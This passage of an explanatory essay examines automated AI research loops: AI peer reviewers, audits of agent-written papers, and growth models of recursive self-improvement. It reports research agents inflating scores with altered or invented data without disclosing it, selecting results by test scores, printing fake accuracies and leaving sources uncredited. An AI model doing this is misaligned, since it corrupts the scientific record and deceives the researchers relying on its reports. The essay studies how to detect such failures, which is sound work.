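More recent AI reviewers give good feedback on genuine research. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. They rated reviews by Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro about as highly as those of the best human reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported.

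The AI reviewers also tended to make the same criticisms. Pairs of them overlapped on 21.0% of their points, compared with 3.1% for pairs of humans. A panel of AI reviewers therefore provides fewer independent opinions than its size suggests. This is probably even more true of The AI Scientist's five reviews, which all come from one model. Averaging them removes some random variation but doesn't correct for problems the model consistently misses.

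### What the finished paper leaves out

A paper can also mislead unintentionally. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four kinds of bad practice in two systems, Agent Laboratory and the template-free version of The AI Scientist. They invented a task that the systems could not know from their training data. A program had to work out a hidden rule that accepted some rows of coloured shapes and rejected others.

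The first bad practice was choosing convenient benchmarks. Both systems had to pick four of 20 data sets. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, even though the order changed every time. The AI Scientist made 47% of its choices from the easiest group when it could see the best previous score on each data set, compared with 18% when it could not.

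The second was leaked test data. Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so no properly tested program should have scored much above 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had used only part of the data or made up its own, rather than looking at the test labels, and the final papers sometimes did not mention the change. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs. An agent that read only these papers would treat the problem as nearly solved.

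The third was reporting only the more flattering of two measures. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system did this on purpose, but both chose arbitrarily which measures to report. Agent Laboratory reported only one particular measure in all 20 runs when the instructions listed it first.

The clearest problem was the fourth, selecting results by their test scores. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments in which the same one was best in training, validation and testing, then reversed only the test scores. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before. The AI Scientist had never picked the experiment that was worst in training and validation, but after the reversal it did so 49% of the time. Choosing this way turns the test score into an in-loop score, so luck inflates it.

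Luo and colleagues tested whether another language model could detect these practices by giving it 200 projects for each of the four, half of which had the flaw. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the system's logs and code.

An audit of the paper alone is almost worthless, because passing it multiplies the odds that a project is free of the flaw by only about 1.05. When the audit includes logs and code, the factor is about 3.2, twice that of the automated reviewer but far below the 9 assumed for replication. The 3.2 figure may be optimistic, because the researchers planted some of the flaws themselves, and planted flaws may be easier to find. This kind of audit also depends on complete logs.

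### Old ideas in new words

Honest experiments add little if they test an idea already in the literature. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to presume that 50 AI-generated research documents were plagiarized and to look for the sources, whereas earlier studies had asked experts how novel such ideas seemed. If an expert found a source, Gupta and Pruthi asked its authors to confirm the match.

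The experts gave 24% of the documents one of the top two plagiarism scores, and the original authors confirmed these cases. The top score meant that the method matched an earlier one step by step, and the second meant that the document borrowed substantially from earlier work. The figure was 36% with unconfirmed cases included. None of the plagiarized documents credited their sources. Automated plagiarism detectors did badly, mainly because they failed to find the right source for comparison.

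The paper's peer reviewers objected that 40 of the 50 documents came from a single system, that the experts picked which documents to examine, and that the study had no control group of human papers. They also said that an instruction to presume plagiarism might lead people to see it everywhere. Gupta and Pruthi compared the instruction to looking for bugs in software, where people find more if they assume there are some, and others can then check whether each one is real.

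Gupta and Pruthi had no control group, so they searched old conference reviews for complaints about plagiarism and found them for 0.8–6.3% of human papers. This comparison is weak because the conference reviewers had not been looking for plagiarism, and Gupta and Pruthi themselves argue that experts miss it unless they look. A fair control would ask the same experts to look for plagiarism in human papers.

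People also dispute what counts as copying. The AI Scientist team has argued that many of the overlaps are missing citations, which are common in human papers too. Most research reuses earlier methods, and people can reasonably disagree about when a variation becomes a new idea. Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a commentary that places responsibility for proper attribution on the scientists who use AI, but an autonomous loop may produce a paper that no scientist has read.

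A copied result may be true and useful, so it doesn't add an error to the record as a false one does. But it makes the loop look more productive than it is, because an advance that came from the outside literature is recorded as the loop's own.

### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its first author and also used AI reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

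| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 315 |
| Complete, and reviewed by three language models | 253 |
| Average AI score of at least 4 out of 6, and then reviewed by a human expert | 79 |
| Accepted | 48 |

The three AI reviewers had the same instructions but applied very different standards. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.2. On the 79 papers that a human also reviewed, GPT-5's scores differed from the human ones by 0.9 points on average, and Gemini's by 2.7. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that the authors had either left experiments unfinished or shown only the positive results.

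The AI reviewers were better at spotting contradictions within a paper. One flagged that the text and a table gave different values for the same statistic, and all three flagged that another paper's abstract did not match its contents. These checks need only the paper itself, which may be why language models do them well.

A separate program searched the web for each submission's references and found them all for only about 44% of submissions. The others had at least one reference that might have been invented, although a failed search does not prove that it was.

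Human experts found some of the papers interesting and well supported, and others technically correct but uncreative. Papers with more human involvement did better. AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23% of submissions, but in only 15% of accepted papers. The experts never saw the 174 papers that the AI reviewers had ranked lower, so nobody knows how many good papers the first stage discarded.

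### Checks that go beyond the paper

A loop can use stronger filters if it keeps the evidence behind each paper. These filters catch different errors, so combining them makes sense.

| Filter | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking citations | Invented references, and real ones that do not support the claim | Errors in the cited work |
| Comparing the paper with its code and logs | Wrong numbers, undisclosed changes to the data, methods that differ from the description | Mistakes that the paper and code share |
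| Re-running the code | Results that do not reappear | A faulty test, or code that prints invented results |
| Independent replication with new code | Results that depend on a bug or on luck | Mistakes that both teams make |
| Formal proof | Any invalid step | A formal statement that does not match the intended question |

A citation check has to confirm that the cited paper exists and that it supports the claim attached to it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that a reference can pass the first test and fail the second. A web search for the title, like the one at Agents4Science, will not catch this. The checklist in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) therefore requires an auditor to read each cited source and confirm that it supports the claim. The auditor also has to compare experimental values with the raw results and check that every function named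 in the paper exists in the code.

Google researchers, some of whom also worked on ScientistTwo, built such checks into an earlier system. *ScientistOne* (2026) requires every claim to trace back through a recorded chain of evidence to a source, such as an experiment log or a published paper. Before producing the final version of a paper, the system checks each claim in the draft against its stated source. A separate audit compares finished papers with their code, results and references. The researchers audited 60 papers from four systems and found at least one kind of failure in every system except their own. This result is encouraging, but an outside audit would be stronger evidence because the same team designed both the system and the audit.

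A complete chain of evidence establishes that the paper describes what happened, but the experiment itself may still be flawed. If the electricity loop accidentally trained its forecasting model on the test data, the paper could still report the resulting forecast error correctly, with every number traceable to a genuine log.

Re-running code has a similar limit. In AgentRxiv, some of the agents' programs printed realistic accuracies without testing anything, and re-running them would print the same numbers. Somebody also has to read the code, and automated readers make mistakes. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) contains an AI audit of a submission that implemented BadScientist. The auditor correctly noted that the experimental results were missing, but it also flagged models such as GPT-5 and o3 as nonexistent, although they did exist.

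Writing new code from the paper's description is a better test, because a bug in the original is unlikely to reappear. The test is less independent if the same language model writes both versions, since both may reflect the same misunderstanding of the problem. The factor of 9 assumed earlier would then be too high. If the replication let through half of the bad papers instead of a tenth, the share of deserving papers in the first example would rise from 15% to only 24%, instead of 61%. Research City's skeptics, agents who earn grants by testing other labs' claims, have an incentive to look for errors but may miss the same ones as the agents they check.

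Formal proof is the strongest check where it applies, but most claims in machine learning are about how programs behave on real data, and no proof can settle those.

All of these checks take time and computing power, and a loop produces papers quickly. *From Fluent to Verifiable* calls research auditable only if checking a claim takes far less effort than producing it. Proofs in formal language easily meet this condition, but an experiment that took a month on 16 GPUs may take another month to replicate. Operators might therefore check every paper's citations and numbers, and save full replication for results that many later projects want to use.

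### Correct but unimportant

None of the stronger filters can detect whether a result is useful. On EinsteinArena, agents repeatedly raised a lower bound, and the verifier correctly accepted each improvement, but the improvements were useless because mathematicians already knew that the quantity was exactly 1.

Correctness is easier to check than importance because the code, data or proof already exists when the paper is finished. Two competent auditors who inspect it should eventually agree. Importance depends largely on what other people or agents later do with the result. The picture of an alien's face on Picbreeder became important only after someone turned it into a picture of a car. Reviewers have to guess at this later use, which is probably one reason human reviewers disagree so much.

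An automated reviewer can also guess which ideas matter, but its guesses are hard to correct. If a loop rejects an idea as unimportant, no later agent builds on it, and the operators never find out whether the rejection was a mistake. Nam and colleagues report that ScientistTwo's papers scored higher with an automated reviewer than the average accepted paper at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. But a fabricated paper can also score well, so these scores are weak evidence that ScientistTwo's papers matter more.

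A loop could avoid some of this guessing by judging correctness and importance separately. It could admit every result that passes the checks for correctness, then measure each one's importance by how much later work fails without it, as in the test for descent. Counting citations would be easier, but agents would have a strong incentive to add needless ones if citations decided who got computing time. The removal test is slow, though, and it favours results that agents happened to pick up early. A large archive would also still need to judge importance when deciding which papers the next agent reads first.

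## Would a working loop speed up or slow down?

A loop could pass all four tests for cumulative progress and still take longer and longer to make each advance. Every result in the archive gives later agents something to build on, but the easiest discoveries tend to come first. Economists have studied this tension for decades because long-run growth depends on new ideas, and their standard model applies fairly well to research loops.

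### The idea production function

The model relates the growth of knowledge to research effort and to the knowledge that already exists:

dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge, and dA/dt is how fast it grows. A has to stand for something measurable, such as the number of transistors that fit on a chip. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers or agents at work, and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

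The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more agents work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many agents make progress twice as fast. λ is usually lower, because agents duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many agents.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It is positive if earlier results mostly help the search, for instance by providing better tools, and negative if they mostly make it harder because the easy discoveries are gone.

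With constant effort, θR^λ is a fixed number c, and φ alone determines the shape of progress:

- If φ = 1, then dA/dt = cA, and knowledge grows exponentially: A = A₀e^(ct), where A₀ is the starting level.
- If φ = 0, then dA/dt = c, and knowledge grows by the same amount every year: A = A₀ + ct.
- If φ = −1, then dA/dt = c/A. Multiplying both sides by A and integrating gives A² = A₀² + 2ct, so knowledge eventually grows like the square root of time.

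The table shows the results for a starting level of 1 and a c of 0.1 per year.

| φ | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| −1 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

A loop can keep slowing down without reaching a ceiling. With φ = −1, knowledge takes 15 years to grow from 1 to 2, 60 to grow from 2 to 4, and 240 to grow from 4 to 8, but it eventually passes any given level. The kissing number in 11 dimensions does have a maximum, so a loop that works on nothing else must eventually stop improving, whatever the value of φ. Plateaus in single runs are also poor evidence about φ, because other runs of the same agent often got further.

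### Moore's law

The best-known measurements of this slowdown come from outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of A divided by research effort. Its main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), an article on an earlier version of the paper, puts the decline at about 6.8% a year.

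These numbers give a rough value for φ. Dividing the production function by A gives the growth rate, θ · R^λ · A^(φ−1). If λ is 1, effort has to grow (1 − φ) times as fast as A to keep that rate constant. A doubling every two years is a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year, and effort grew by about 6.8% a year. So 1 − φ is about 6.8/35, or 0.2, and φ is about 0.8.

Existing knowledge about chips therefore helped a great deal, but not enough to keep growth exponential without more people. With constant effort and a φ of 0.8, knowledge in the example above would reach 243 after 100 years, far more than 11 but far less than 22,026.

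Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms. They took the usual rates of improvement as given and calculated how much research effort it took to sustain them. As the blog Nintil points out, they did not argue that progress itself had slowed. Nintil also mentions a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that extended the finding beyond the United States.

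The main objection is that research productivity is very hard to measure. A doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors by about a million over 40 years. Measured by transistors added per year instead of percentage growth, each researcher is now more than 50,000 times as productive as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues had a good reason to use percentages, since they wanted to test the assumption in many growth models that a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant percentage growth rate. But their conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find depends on that choice of measure.

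Effort is just as hard to count. Chip researchers also worked on power use, reliability and cost, so counting all their work as effort to increase transistor density understates their productivity.

Whether a research loop appears to slow down also depends on how progress is measured. An image classifier that goes from 98% to 99% accuracy has gained one percentage point, which looks like a slowdown after earlier gains of ten, but it has also halved its error rate. An estimate of φ for a loop means little unless the researchers say which measure they used and why.

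### When better AI means more researchers

So far, effort has been constant or has grown because people paid for more of it. A loop that improves AI software could raise its own research effort. Let A now measure how efficiently AI software uses chips, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many equally capable agents. If the number of chips C is fixed and agents do all the research, then R = C · A. Substituting this into the production function gives

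dA/dt = θ · C^λ · A^(λ+φ),

and dividing by A gives the growth rate

(dA/dt)/A = θ · C^λ · A^(λ+φ−1).

If λ + φ is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the loop is improving its own researchers.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If λ + φ is 1.3, the next three take about 9.7, 7.9 and 6.4 months. If it is 0.8, they take about 13.8, 15.8 and 18.2 months. At 1.3, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within 64 months. No program can become infinitely efficient, so the formula must become inaccurate before then, and even an accelerating loop would eventually reach a limit.

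Many people in AI expect this kind of runaway acceleration, often called an intelligence explosion. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) takes a sceptical view.

Researchers usually express the threshold using a single number, r = λ/(1 − φ), which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of 1.2, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The middle value is just above the threshold, but the range covers outcomes from progress that soon fades to progress that accelerates dramatically. The data are poor because AI companies rarely publish how much effort went into each improvement. Staff, chips and software efficiency have also all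 grown at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what caused what.

Experts are divided. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some observers think AI companies are on the way to fully automated research and rapid acceleration, while others see the use of AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

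### Experiments need chips

The derivation above leaves out experiments. An agent can propose a new training method for language models in minutes, but testing it requires training a model, and adding agents does not increase the number of chips available for that.

A simple way to include this is to treat effort as a mixture of agents L and computing power for experiments K:

R = L^a · K^(1−a),

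where a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the agents. If L grows with A while K stays fixed, the condition for acceleration becomes aλ + φ > 1. With a λ of 0.5 and a φ of 0.8, the loop accelerates only if a is above 0.4. If experiments matter more than that, the same loop slows down.

This version may still be too optimistic, because it assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test, additional agents add nothing once there are more ideas than the chips can test. Effort is then constant again, and with φ below 1, growth slows.

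Which version is closer to the truth depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, or how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, agents alone can raise effort only up to a limit. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it from data on four AI companies. One form of their model gave 2.58, which would mean researchers can replace computing power quite easily. Another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, gave about zero. With so little data, a reasonable change in the assumptions reverses the conclusion.

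More efficient training methods can ease a shortage of chips by reducing the compute each experiment needs, and good researchers help by wasting fewer experiments. Agents can also test ideas on small models first, as Karpathy's did. But the ranking of methods can change with scale, so the most important claims still need large experiments. The Decoder describes Anthropic's most ambitious scenario as full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors and the only remaining limit on the pace is computing power.

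### What the companies reported in autumn 2026

The largest experiments on AI research loops are probably taking place inside AI companies, where agents now do much of the daily work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is hard for outsiders to check.

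Claude's research judgement also seems to have improved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test based on difficult moments in real research sessions, when the next step was unclear. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in August that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code that went into its production systems. Even so, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

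Google DeepMind was more reserved. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it said AI was automating some components of the work, with humans still involved. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an October article by Decrypt, the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that, according to Argon's model card, the model had not reached Google DeepMind's critical levels for either automating or accelerating machine-learning research.

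A few weeks later, the head of the lab gave AI much more credit. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu said in an interview published on 29 November that much of the lab's recent progress was due to recursive self-improvement. He was referring to AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. He also said this had contributed to faster releases.

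This is not necessarily a reversal. Chip density grew at a steady rate for decades while research effort rose 18-fold. The additional researchers were a major factor in that growth even though they did not accelerate it, because it would have slowed without them. AI assistance could likewise supply the extra effort that harder problems demand at Google DeepMind. Alternatively, progress may have sped up in the meantime, or an executive may speak more loosely in an interview than a company does in a safety report. Faster releases alone would not show that progress has sped up, since a lab can also release smaller improvements more often.

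Evidence from outside the companies is still limited. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers "no", based on early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. Neither result shows how fast research is moving inside a company.

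### Share of work and speed of progress

The share of work that AI does can change without the speed of progress changing, and vice versa. Anthropic's 26% therefore does not imply a 26% speed-up, and a company whose AI writes nearly all its code is not necessarily progressing ten times as fast.

Suppose AI does 26% of the work on a project instantly, while the rest takes as long as before. The project then needs 74% of its former time, so it goes 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. In general, doing a share s of the work instantly speeds up a project by a factor of 1/(1 − s), a rule known as Amdahl's law. This is why automatic coding can have a modest effect. If coding used to take 30% of a project's time and AI does 90% of the coding instantly, the project still needs 73% of its former time.

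The share of work done by agents can also rise without any speed-up. For example, a laboratory that completes 100 important tasks a month might get agents that add 35 minor tasks nobody would have bothered with otherwise. The agents would then do 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, but the important tasks would take as long as before.

The total speed-up could also be greater than 1.35, because Claude presumably helps with much of the 74% of Anthropic's work that humans lead and may make that work faster.

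Faster work does not translate directly into faster progress either. With a λ of 0.5, twice the effort raises the pace of progress by only 41%, and if φ is below 1, harder problems offset part of that gain. To measure acceleration, a company would have to track how quickly capabilities rise on the same tests over a long period, and separate the effect of AI assistance from that of more chips and staff. Google DeepMind's capability index comes closer to this than an estimate of who led the work does.

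### Waiting for the laboratory

Outside computing, physical tests are often the scarce resource. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. They said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. If they normally work 40 hours a week and spend all the saved time on research, they could do about 20% more research.

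But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. The figures are the scientists' own impressions, and two of the three organisations behind the study sell or develop AI. That makes the reported growth in backlogs more convincing, because it doesn't help to sell AI. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Google DeepMind's set of interviews with ten of its researchers and engineers, also calls validating AI-generated ideas the new bottleneck in science.

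A longer list of hypotheses can still lead to more discoveries if a laboratory can tell which ones are more likely to be correct. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and one in ten is correct, so it makes one discovery a month. With AI it has 30 hypotheses a month, three of them correct. If the AI could rank them perfectly, the laboratory would make three discoveries a month with the same ten tests. If the ranking were no better than chance, it would still make one on average, and the backlog of untested hypotheses would grow by 20 every month.

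Agents in biomedicine, unlike those in program search, have to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback. Zitnik and colleagues report that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but they consider the evidence for the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, still often anecdotal.

The delay limits how many times a loop can build on its own results. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in about two days. If each experiment took two weeks, as growing cells might, 700 in a row would take almost 27 years. A laboratory could test more ideas per round by running hundreds of experiments at once, but any experiment that depends on an earlier result would still have to wait for a later round, and there would be only 26 rounds a year.

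Noise adds to the delay. A proof checker settles a question in one run, whereas a biological experiment usually only shifts the odds. Suppose a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true and each successful experiment triples the odds in its favour. Four independent successes would raise the chance to 90%. A laboratory can save time by running all four experiments together, but it will spend much of its budget on hypotheses that the first experiment would have ruled out.

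Even the electricity loop, which runs entirely on a computer, has a limit of this kind. Its agents can test a forecast on old records within seconds, but they have to wait for winter to find out how accurate it is during a cold spell in a town that has just installed heat pumps. Adding agents or using faster chips will not shorten that wait.

Zitnik and colleagues propose that, under such conditions, scientists choose which experiments to run, while AI keeps reviewing hypotheses against the accumulating results and records which hypothesis lies behind each result. This could reduce the number of experiments that laboratories run on questions earlier results had already answered, though it would not make any experiment faster.
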